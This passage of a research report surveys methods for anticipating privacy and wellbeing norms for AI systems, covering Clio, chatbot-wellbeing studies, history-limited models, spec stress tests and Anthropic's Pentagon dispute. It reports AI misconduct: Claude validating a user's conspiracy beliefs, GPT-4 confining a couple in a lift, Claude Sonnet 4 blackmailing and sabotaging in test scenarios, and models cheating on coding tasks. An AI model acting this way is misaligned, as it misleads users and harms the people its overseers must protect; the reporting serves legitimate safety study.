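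The effect varied. When the message concerned a third person, recipients became more willing to accept detailed versions from an agent, as long as these did not identify anyone. Averaging across senders, recipients and subjects would have hidden this, and a developer that surveyed only its own users would mostly hear from senders.

*Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers apply contextual integrity to language models, objects that preferences are not norms. Nissenbaum's theory treats privacy as a collective good, so a flow of information can be appropriate even if some of the people involved dislike it. For example, most patients with an infectious disease might prefer that their doctor not report it, but the reporting rule could still be right. The critique accepts surveys as a starting point for further inquiry, which a developer would skip by training a model directly on the average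 rating.

In open discussion, people can raise questions that a grid of parameters leaves out. *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy* (2025) reports on five focus groups in which 11 experts and 26 potential users discussed assistants that would make privacy decisions for people. The participants asked what data such an assistant would use, but they also discussed whether a public body or a company should provide it and how to avoid a monopoly. None of the 108 descriptions of Maya's message would have prompted anyone to bring up monopoly.

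Once researchers have a norm, they can test agents against it. *Capable but Careless* (2026) introduces a test in which agents use ordinary applications and must share the information a task requires while withholding information that would be inappropriate to share in that context. Such a test can show whether a model follows the norm, but not whether the norm is right.

### Looking for patterns in conversations

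Surveys can reveal little about experiences that people have not had. Developers can also learn from users' conversations with their models, which hundreds of millions of people already use. There are too many conversations for anyone to read them all, and most users would not want theirs read.

In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Anthropic's system of the same name as a way to find "unknown unknowns". A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system groups similar summaries, discards groups that come from too few people, and has a model write a title and description for each remaining group. Another model then deletes any description that still contains private information. Analysts can browse the results from broad headings down to narrow ones without deciding beforehand what to look for. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

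In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Anthropic ran it on real conversations after Claude first became able to operate a computer in October 2024, because its staff did not think they could foresee every way the new ability might go wrong.

Clio's published discoveries are less novel than the aim. It found networks of accounts generating spam, people reselling access to Claude, and users producing election campaign material. Anthropic's policies already prohibited all three, so these were hidden violations of known norms. Grouping conversations can show that many people are doing something, but an analyst still has to recognise it as a harm.

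Clio may be more useful for finding false alarms, which users rarely report. Anthropic compared groups of conversations with its safety filters' decisions and found that the filters were wrongly flagging people who wanted help with their CVs, probably because CVs contain much personal information. The filters also wrongly flagged Dungeons & Dragons players who were discussing their characters' weapons.

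Clio's privacy protections make new harms harder to see. Suppose Clio discards any group with fewer than 50 conversations, an example figure from *CLIOPATRA* (2026). In a sample of a million, a harm would have to occur in at least one conversation in 20,000 to avoid being discarded. A new harm would usually be rarer than that. For safety investigations, Anthropic removes the minimum size and can trace results to individual accounts, which solves this problem but reduces privacy.

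### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Observing conversations cannot show whether a chatbot caused a change in its users, so OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran an experiment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported it a month before OpenAI had to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o. The 981 participants who finished had agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

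The table gives the estimated effects on participants' final scores. The voice columns adjust for time spent, and the last column shows the association with longer daily use of ChatGPT.

| Outcome | Neutral voice, compared with text | Expressive voice, compared with text | More daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Socialising with people (0 to 5) | No clear difference | 0.03, not statistically significant | −0.05 |
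| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | 0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | 0.04 |

At ordinary levels of use, participants using text had slightly worse outcomes than those using voice, contrary to the common expectation that a human-sounding voice is more likely to create attachment. OpenAI's researchers had begun with roughly that hypothesis, and a developer acting on it in 2024 might have banned expressive voices and so steered people towards text. The differences were small, since an effect of 0.04 is about a twentieth of the standard deviation of participants' initial loneliness scores (0.77). With longer daily use the advantage of voice faded, and participants with the neutral voice socialised less than those using text.

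The association with daily use is more worrying but harder to interpret, because participants chose how long to talk. Lonely people may have talked more, or talking more may have made them lonelier. The adjustment for time also complicates the voice results, because the assigned format affected how long people talked. They averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, compared with 4.4 with text. Loneliness fell slightly across all groups, but Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot and note that holidays or the season could explain the change. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, and those who left may have reacted differently.

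The questionnaires could only detect kinds of harm that somebody had already described. The scale for emotional dependence, for example, came from research on relationships between people. A harm that only chatbots cause might not have affected any of the four scores.

A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), used automated classifiers to look for signs such as loneliness or affectionate language in more than three million real conversations. It also surveyed 4,076 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode. Even among these heavy users, most rarely or never showed a given sign, but a small number showed some signs in more than half of their conversations.

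Given this concentration, a specification that required the model to discourage attachment in every conversation would annoy nearly everybody in order to reach a few. A rule about a pattern over many weeks would fit the evidence better. OpenAI had these findings in March 2025, seven months before it published its clause on emotional reliance.

### Conversations that people like and may regret

Anthropic's study of weakened judgement, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), offers the best evidence that usage data can reveal an injury before the injured person names it. The researchers used Clio to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025 for three things that could leave people worse off by their own standards: coming to believe something false, letting Claude make moral judgements for them, and letting it decide or act for them on matters involving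 their values.

Since a transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, the study mostly measured the potential for these outcomes. Severe potential for false belief appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. In one example, Claude agreed with a user that their relatives and the intelligence services were conspiring against them. Severe potential for the other two outcomes was less common. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software.

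Some users gave clearer signs. In 0.048% of conversations, they seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, they had done something that conflicted with their own values. In a typical case, a user sent a partner a message that Claude had drafted, then wrote "it wasn't me". These users had reflected on their reliance on Claude and did not endorse it, so it fails the test in Anthropic's constitution.

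The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm more favourably than average. Their ratings were below average where there were signs of a regretted action, but above average where they had apparently adopted a false belief. Like the shipyard workers who thought breathlessness was normal, these users had probably not recognised that they had been harmed. A company that relied on their complaints would not have learned of the harm, and one that trained its model to earn their approval could have made the problem worse, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

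Sharma and colleagues checked this last possibility with a model that Anthropic had trained to score how helpful, honest and harmless answers are. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not make such deference much more or less common. A developer that wants to protect users' judgement would therefore have to train for it specifically.

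This may not have been an injury at all, since the developer chose the definition. Sharma and colleagues concede that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer. Someone who asks Claude to write every message to a new girlfriend may dislike writing. The regrets show that some people later object, but not how many of the satisfied users would.

The measurements are also rough. Claude classified the conversations, and more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. That standard is lenient, because the one-level difference between "mild" and "moderate" decides whether a conversation counts. The study also examined each conversation separately, so it missed anyone who regretted their decision the following week. Among conversations that users rated, potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers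 could not tell whether the model, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

Newspapers had been reporting on chatbots and delusions for months by December 2025, so the study did not anticipate that harm. It was arguably early in covering people who let chatbots make moral judgements and write personal messages for them, which few laws address. But all of its evidence came from people who might already have been harmed.

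### The people the data leave out

In Anthropic's study, the false beliefs that users may have formed were most often about what another person was thinking. Claude told users that their partners were "narcissistic" or "toxic", sometimes after hearing only one side of a quarrel, and some users ended relationships. The partners had at least as much to lose as the users, but they appear in the data only as the users described them, and they could not give Claude's answers a thumbs down. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI interviewed the people around the users in these studies, although a survey of partners, parents and colleagues would be easy to design. People who avoid chatbots because they distrust them are also missing from the data.

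Studying people's conversations to learn what they want kept private may itself involve using that private information. Tran and colleagues found that ChatGPT users cared most about consent and anonymity. Clio protects anonymity fairly well. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the groups that analysts could see. But *CLIOPATRA* describes a way to extract private information from summaries of this kind, and Tamkin and colleagues themselves warn that a summary might expose a community without identifying any individual.

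Clio does worse on consent. Anthropic relies on its privacy policy, which permits it to analyse aggregated and anonymised conversations. In the toy survey, a privacy policy was one of the least persuasive justifications. The HEW committee would probably have asked whether people who wanted help with a breakup had agreed to take part in research on dependence. OpenAI obtained explicit consent from the participants in its trial and paid each $100 for finishing.

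Asking every user for permission would answer the objection but change the results. Many of the people who care most about privacy would refuse, so a developer looking for unrecognised privacy interests would lose data from the users most likely to have them.

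## Experiments on foresight and on values in unforeseen cases

Surveys and usage data come from people who already have a technology or can at least picture it. Researchers have also tested whether AI models can predict which norms people will come to hold. Developers have mostly tested whether models behave well in situations that their training did not cover. A model could have either ability without the other. It might forecast norms accurately but ignore its own forecasts, or behave carefully without being able to predict what people will demand in ten years.

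### Learning values century by century

*ProgressGym*, by Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), was an early attempt to test prediction. They worried that assistants trained on today's opinions would entrench today's moral mistakes, a danger that Tomašev and colleagues later modelled. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, almost all in English, and sorted it by century. For each of the nine centuries, they further trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3 model on that century's text, producing 18 models that stand in for the people of their time.

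The researchers measured each model's values by asking it 5,104 questions, many of them moral dilemmas, and condensing the answers into 19 numbers. They counted two models as similar if their 19 numbers formed similar patterns.

A separate AI model then learns from each stand-in's preferences, one century at a time. In the "following" task, it should match the values of the current century. In the "prediction" task, it is scored on how closely it matches the values of later centuries, with more weight on the distant ones. In the "co-evolution" task, the stand-in also learns from the model, and the score depends on whether the stand-in still moves towards the values that emerged historically.

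The simplest approach retrains the AI model on each century's preferences as they arrive. The alternative projects past changes forward and trains the model on the projected preferences. Qiu and colleagues combined each approach with two standard training methods, RLHF and DPO. RLHF first trains a separate model to score answers, while DPO learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the best score for each combination.

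| Approach | Following, RLHF | Following, DPO | Prediction, RLHF | Prediction, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on current preferences | 4.3 | 7.0 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Project trends, simpler version | 6.2 | 6.9 | 27.2 | 31.3 |
| Project trends, more complex version | 6.8 | 6.7 | 29.5 | 30.1 |

The model with the highest prediction score did not project trends. Projecting trends raised scores under RLHF but slightly lowered them under DPO, where they were higher to begin with. In the co-evolution task, the more complex projection narrowly scored highest, at 39.0 against 38.6 for retraining. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and acknowledge that their stand-ins reflect historical changes in values poorly. That may explain why a model without projection scored highest on prediction. If the stand-ins for different centuries have similar values, a model that copies the present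 already resembles the future.

Even a clear success would fall short of anticipating a norm. Nineteen numbers might show that a society was coming to care more about fairness, but a New York advertiser in 1889 would not have learned from them to get written consent before using somebody's portrait.

### Forecasting opinions, rulings and harms

Opinion polls allow more specific forecasts. In 2019, Pontus Strimling and colleagues tested a theory on 44 years of American polling in *The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change*. They found that positions gained support over time if people could defend them with arguments about harm and fairness, and gained it faster if those arguments clearly favoured one side. A developer could apply this to a new dispute, but only if pollsters already knew what question to ask. Almost any proposed privacy norm also has a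 harm argument behind it, so checking for one would rule out few norms.

Language models are very good at judging the norms people hold now. In a 2025 study, *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling and colleagues had models estimate how appropriate people would find 555 everyday situations. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average rating than any human participant. That skill should help a model follow OpenAI's instruction to respect social norms, but it should not help with a device so new that people have not yet formed opinions about it.

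Legal forecasters have concentrated on individual cases. In 2017, Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman described a statistical model that predicts whether the US Supreme Court will reverse the lower court. Using only information available before each decision, it was correct for 70.2% of outcomes between 1816 and 2015. A forecast of this kind could have correctly predicted in 1967 that Charles Katz would win his appeal over the telephone booth, but not that the court would stop requiring a physical intrusion.

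Other researchers have had language models list the harms a new product might cause. In 2023, Zana Buçinca and colleagues introduced AHA!, a system that combines common AI failures with the people they might affect. Crowd workers and a language model then describe the resulting harms. The system produced 4,113 descriptions of harms for five imagined products. The researchers scored these for meaningfulness and variety, and found that people and the model together gave more variety than either alone. The following year, Zijie Wang and colleagues tested Farsight, a tool that shows developers possible harms while they write a prompt. After using it, the 42 participants were better at identifying harms on their own. Julia Barnett, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos had GPT-4 write scenarios about AI's effects on the media, and 234 people rated them for severity, plausibility and other qualities.

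These scores measure whether a list seems sensible to people at the time. A developer choosing what to work on needs to know that, but the scores are a poor test of foresight, because the harms people overlook may be the ones that seem implausible beforehand.

A better score would compare each list with what later happened, but a list this long can match by luck. AHA! listed about 823 possible harms per product, so if each had even a 0.1% chance of a lucky match, the chance of at least one would be about 56%. Scorers would need to limit the length of the list or count the false alarms.

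### When the model has read the answer

Researchers can test a model on past harms instead of waiting ten years for new ones. But a current model asked which interests the Kodak threatened has already been trained on Warren and Brandeis's article. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, point out that such apparent foresight "could simply be memorized hindsight". Researchers call this lookahead bias. *ProgressGym* is also open to this bias, because Llama 3 was trained on modern text before it was trained on thirteenth-century text.

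Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events does not reliably prevent lookahead bias. In 2025, Suproteem Sarkar and Keyon Vafa found this bias when they had language models predict companies' risks from earnings calls and election winners from candidates' biographies. They also found problems with prompts meant to prevent it.

The cleaner solution is to leave the later history out of the training text, and several groups have now built models this way. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish writing from before 1918 and lists others, including the Ranke-4B family, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented a model trained only on English text from before 1931. They hope to learn whether it can come up with later inventions.

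Talkie's unaided forecasts are poor. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, they treat a second world war as doubtful and describe 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. The model might still show foresight about norms, because a tester can describe the new technology to it and ask only what people ought to worry about. The description removes some of what Hart calls ignorance of fact.

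Luo and colleagues asked their own model, TypewriterLM, and four others about 1,744 historical events, some before each model's cutoff and some after. The table gives the results under the more lenient marking, which did not require the correct year.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Earlier events it knew | Later events it knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% |
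| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.3 billion | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Very little later history got into any of these models, but that is impressive only in a model with some historical knowledge. TimeCapsuleLLM, the only one whose text ends before 1890, recognised almost no events from its own period. Talkie is the best of them, yet *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, gives it 22.6 for historical knowledge, compared with 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. If a history-limited model fails to foresee a norm, it may be too weak to make inferences that a well-read person of the time could have made.

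The remaining leaks also matter more for norms than for events. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced the leak to journal volumes that passed the filter because library catalogues date a journal by its first issue, even when the volumes were published decades later. They warn that later social values may have leaked too, which would be much harder to detect than a date.

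Modern values can also enter a model when researchers teach it to answer questions. GPT-1900 learned from a modern model's answers, and Talkie's developers used feedback from a modern AI. A modern judge that rewards considerate answers could teach a model trained on text up to 1930 to value consent in a way that few people did then. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM's example answers only from words in historical documents, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus, a modern model, still wrote the first questions to go with those answers.

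### A test on the hand-held camera

The tests by Luo and colleagues cover events, general reasoning and instruction following, but do not cover foresight about norms. The Kodak camera would suit a test of that foresight because the law that followed it is well documented.

The researchers would train a model on text from before 1890, preferably from before the Kodak went on sale in 1888, and check the date of every journal volume. They would then describe the camera, including its size, speed and hundred-picture roll of film, in the language of the time and ask for exactly ten rules to govern its use. A model trained only to continue text could instead complete a magazine article that begins with the same description.

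Before reading any of the model's answers, historians would list the norms for cameras that law or custom later adopted, such as New York's requirement of written consent to use a person's picture in advertising. The list should distinguish the harms that the Kodak introduced from older ones. A model that objected to circulating portraits without permission would only be repeating what it had read, but one that proposed a rule against secretly photographing strangers would show more foresight.

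The judges should not know which rules the model wrote for the camera. The researchers could mix them with rules it wrote for other inventions, such as the fountain pen, and reword any that named the device. Judges would then compare each rule with the camera's history and mark it as a hit or a false alarm, as defined at the start of this report. The share of fountain-pen rules marked as hits would show how often rules match that history by luck.

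Testing one invention would not be enough to rule out luck. If each rule has a 10% chance of matching by luck, at least three of ten rules would match about 7% of the time. With 20 inventions and 200 rules, about 20 rules would match by luck, so 60 matches would be very strong evidence of foresight, even if the rules for one invention overlap somewhat.

Researchers could not use the camera test on Talkie, because its training data may include forty years of writing on privacy. They could instead run a similar test on computerised records. They would describe a machine that stores and links files on every citizen, then compare the rules Talkie proposes with the five principles that the HEW committee published in 1973.

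Using models with more recent training cutoffs would make the test more relevant to AI. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with a cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, the largest with four billion parameters. Researchers could take a model with a 2016 cutoff, a year before the first press reports of sexual deepfakes, and prompt it with a description of software that puts one person's face on another's body. If the model generates a rule against sexual deepfakes, that would suggest that the developers who later missed this harm could have foreseen it by reasoning from what people had already written.

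### Requests that divide the models

Conduct in unforeseen cases is hard to test because nobody can write a test for a case they have not imagined. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, partly addressed this by having AI models write the cases. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a model wrote requests in which serving one value meant neglecting the other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting that promises, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's computing costs.

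The researchers collected answers from twelve models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model rated how far each answer favoured or opposed each value, from 0 to 6. More than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that models disagree where their specifications are unclear. To test this, they had three AI judges check the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Each row in the table covers 1,000 requests, and an answer counts as a failure if most judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

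| Requests | All five models complied | All five models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's five | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When five models give quite different answers to a request and all of them violate the Spec, the Spec itself may well be at fault. Zhang and colleagues found requests where helping broke a safety rule and refusing broke the instruction to assume that users mean well. In other cases, responses differed in how helpful they were, but the Spec was too coarse to distinguish between them. Every model refused to explain how to build a gun from household items, and every refusal complied with the Spec, although only some suggested other ways for the user to stay safe.

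The judges often disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1% of 5,000 answers, and OpenAI's o3 to 35.5%. Agreement among the three judges was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. One answer left evolution and climate change out of a home science curriculum at a parent's request. Claude judged the answer inaccurate because of the omissions, while o3 found nothing false in it.

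A developer could use this method to find cases like Sam's request about Dana's health before any user sends one. But the method relies on disagreement between models, so it misses harms that all of them fail to detect. If all twelve models had drafted the email that revealed a pregnancy, the method would have missed that case. The cases also start from values that Claude had already expressed, so the method is better at exposing conflicts between known interests than at discovering new ones.

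### One rule, several readings

A specification covers unforeseen cases only through someone's interpretation of its words. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger with a conversation in which GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. GPT-4 shut a couple in the lift for their own safety after it was told of a deadly epidemic and a lockdown. It released them only when it judged that keeping them there risked more harm.

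To measure the problem, He and colleagues turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into rules and had five open models judge whether real chatbot answers complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The judges split in over 85% of conversations on the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

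Courts reduce such disagreement with conventions for reading statutes, so the researchers gave the judges similar instructions, such as to read a rule narrowly or according to its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, the judges generally agreed with each other more when they had an instruction, although the best instruction varied by rule. OpenAI also has a convention of this kind. It wants the Spec's preamble to help resolve ambiguities in the rest of the text.

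Rewording the rules worked better. He and colleagues had one model read each rule in twelve different ways, and measured disagreement on a scale from 0 (all readings agree) to 1 (they split evenly). One rule required answers to "respect everyone's privacy", along with their independence, reputation and property. Changing "respect" to "not infringe upon" reduced average disagreement over 5,000 conversations from 0.345 to 0.096. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning.

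The change in wording may matter more than He and colleagues thought. Most conversations have nothing to do with privacy. A cake recipe infringes nobody's privacy, but readers could disagree about whether it respects everyone's privacy. Much of the improvement may therefore come from conversations that don't involve privacy. The old wording could also support a duty to act, such as warning a user that a draft reveals a colleague's illness, while the new wording mainly forbids the model to do harm itself. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may not match what the rule's writer intended. The old, broader wording might have given more protection against a harm that the writer did not foresee.

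### Training in reasons and in good conduct

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested a version of Anthropic's argument for teaching a model the reasons behind its principles. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time on average.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations, but misconduct fell only to 15%. They then used examples in which the assistant also discussed the ethics of its choice, and misconduct fell to about 3%. The assistant behaved acceptably in both sets, so the reasoning seems to explain most of the difference.

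A third set of examples tested whether the lesson carried over to a different kind of task, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. A small set of these conversations worked as well as a set of imitation temptations 28 times its size. The constitution contributed to this result. When the researchers skipped the last step of preparing the conversations, in which Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view, misconduct rose to 19%.

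In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems. None of the stories targeted blackmail, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The researchers do not fully understand why these methods work, and they ran most of the experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI reached a compatible result by rewarding good conduct directly. For *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, they wrote conversations in twelve fields to train fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and protecting people's ability to make their own decisions. They used these conversations for 5% of one stage of a model's training and compared that model with one that received only the standard training. The new model did better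 on 44 of 53 evaluations and significantly worse on three. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

To test transfer between fields more strictly, the researchers trained another model, rewarding good conduct only in conversations about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On programming tasks that tempt a model to cheat because they have no honest solution, its score rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where a higher score means less cheating.

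A control experiment tested whether the topics alone could explain the gains. A model trained on the same conversations as the first, but rewarded for ordinary helpfulness, did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations. The model rewarded for good conduct improved significantly on seven.

On OpenAI's test of unhealthy emotional reliance, one of the harms in the five cases, the model trained in all twelve fields scored a perfect 1.000, compared with 0.825 for the standard model. Jagadeesh and colleagues had not built the training data around chatbot dependence, so training in general good conduct apparently carried over to this specific harm. But the harm was well known by 2026, and the model's pretraining data probably included text about it.

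Most of this evidence is weakened because it tests norms that were already in the models' training data. Kutasov and colleagues chose models that had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so that data could not have included the test. But it certainly included statements that blackmail is wrong. These experiments show that training can lead a model to apply a familiar norm in an unfamiliar situation. That would have helped someone like Manola, who suffered an old kind of injury inflicted with a new device. The experiments do not show whether a model would protect an interest that nobody had yet named.

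The yearly models could help here too. Researchers could take one whose training text ended before a harm became public, train it further in reasons or in good conduct, and then ask it to do something that would cause that harm. If a model from 2016 refused to put an actress's face into a pornographic film, it would have refused without having read about deepfakes.

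## Company rules set before law: whether they hold and who may set them

A model's refusal protects people only while its developer keeps the rule behind it, and only if the user cannot easily get the harmful task done elsewhere. Face recognition provides fifteen years of evidence on both conditions. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department tested them again, with the government as the customer.

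### The face search that Google withheld

In May 2011, Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, told a technology conference that the company had built software to identify people from photographs of their faces and had decided not to release it. As far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then withheld. He thought people could use it in very bad ways as well as very good ones. Google later sorted the faces in users' own photo collections but did not let users look up a stranger.

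Schmidt's statement is dated, describes a specific product, and came before the first widely reported harm. In early 2016, a Russian service called FindFace began matching photographs against profiles on the social network VKontakte, and by April some users were exposing women who had appeared in pornography. Google had therefore anticipated the harm by about five years, but Illinois had already passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008. The state acted after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt and people wondered who would buy the prints. The Act requires companies to get written consent before they scan someone's face, which would be nearly impossible for a search engine that identifies strangers.

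Clearview AI, founded in 2017, built a product much like the one Google had withheld. It copied photographs from Facebook, YouTube and other sites without asking the people in them. When the *New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020, Clearview had about three billion pictures, and more than 600 law enforcement agencies had recently started using its product. Google demanded that Clearview stop copying from YouTube.

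Google's restraint may have given the public a few extra years without face search engines. Some of the delay was probably technical, though, since face recognition became much more accurate from about 2014, and an earlier search engine might have made too many mistakes to become popular.

The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under the Illinois Act, and in 2022 the company agreed to stop offering its database to most private businesses in the United States. In a separate class action, the lawyers negotiated a stake in Clearview's future value instead of cash. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that an appeals court threw out that deal in July 2026 because a representative of the nationwide class should have agreed to such "meager" benefits first. *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges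 say* (Bilyk, 2026) reports that the judges thought the deal served largely to preserve the lawyers' chance of a large payout.

European regulators were harsher. France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands each fined Clearview €20 million or more. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned face recognition databases built by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras, which is close to the norm Google set itself in 2011. Britain fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022, and the company was still contesting the fine before the Court of Appeal in October 2026. The company argues that its software does not monitor anyone's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The campaign group Privacy International replies that serving foreign police does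 not exempt a company from British data law (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

Meanwhile, American officials keep buying Clearview's product. Cushing and Masnick, of the technology site Techdirt, count the US immigration enforcement agency among the company's customers. The product is also gaining new functions. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a tool that could follow a face match with automated research on the person's background and associates.

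A Kentucky case shows how little an organisation's own rule may help. Police in Florence had a policy that face recognition could supply leads but could not by itself establish a suspect's identity. Alain Vizcay Osorio alleges that a detective arrested him for cheque fraud in 2024 based only on a match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026, a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed, holding that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an AI system's uncorroborated conclusion, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). If Osorio is right, the detective violated a policy that already set much the same limit, but he had less reason to fear the policy than he now has to fear the court.

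### Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024, through the contractor Palantir. From March 2025, the Pentagon used a special version of Claude under a policy that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon seems not to have objected to the policy at first. According to Judge Rita Lin's order of March 2026, republished as *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

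That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed, except for the two uses its policy already ruled out. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop the exceptions. Its chief executive refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with the company. He also designated it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems.

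Anthropic gave two reasons for its surveillance exception. The first was that it believed Claude might accidentally break civil liberties laws by retrieving much more information than an analyst intended. The second was that those laws have gaps. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that such surveillance is legal only because "the law has not yet caught up" with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless by itself, but AI can automatically assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, and can do this for a whole population.

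Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) explains how the gap arose. In 2018, the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of someone's location records, and in June 2026 it extended the rule to shorter periods. Federal agencies argue that the rule covers only records they compel a company to produce, so they need no warrant to buy similar records from data brokers. The House of Representatives passed a bill against some of these purchases in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up.

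Language models make the purchased records more revealing. Older software linked files that shared an identifier, such as a telephone number, after analysts had sorted the material into categories. A language model can read unsorted posts and reports, recognise an anonymous writer by style and subject, and infer political views the writer never stated. An analyst could ask it who in a dataset is likely to attend a protest. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used about 1,500 agents to keep files on at least 100,000 Americans. The labour required limited how many people the Army could watch, and AI largely removes that limit.

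Amodei's argument extends an old protection to a new method, as Brandeis's dissent on wiretapping did. Anthropic was early on the purchases themselves but did not anticipate them, since the news site Motherboard had reported in 2020 that the military was buying location data from a Muslim prayer app. Anthropic has a better claim to have anticipated the harm if that harm is a language model profiling Americans in bulk for the military, which nobody had publicly documented when Anthropic set the rule. The rule is also narrower than the interest behind it, because Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence work and its exception therefore gives little protection to people outside the United States.

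### The government's answer

Government officials objected to a supplier having the last word on how they used a lawful tool. Voters can remove a president, but they did not choose Anthropic's managers and cannot dismiss them. This argument does not depend on the government wanting to spy on anyone. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he pointed out is illegal.

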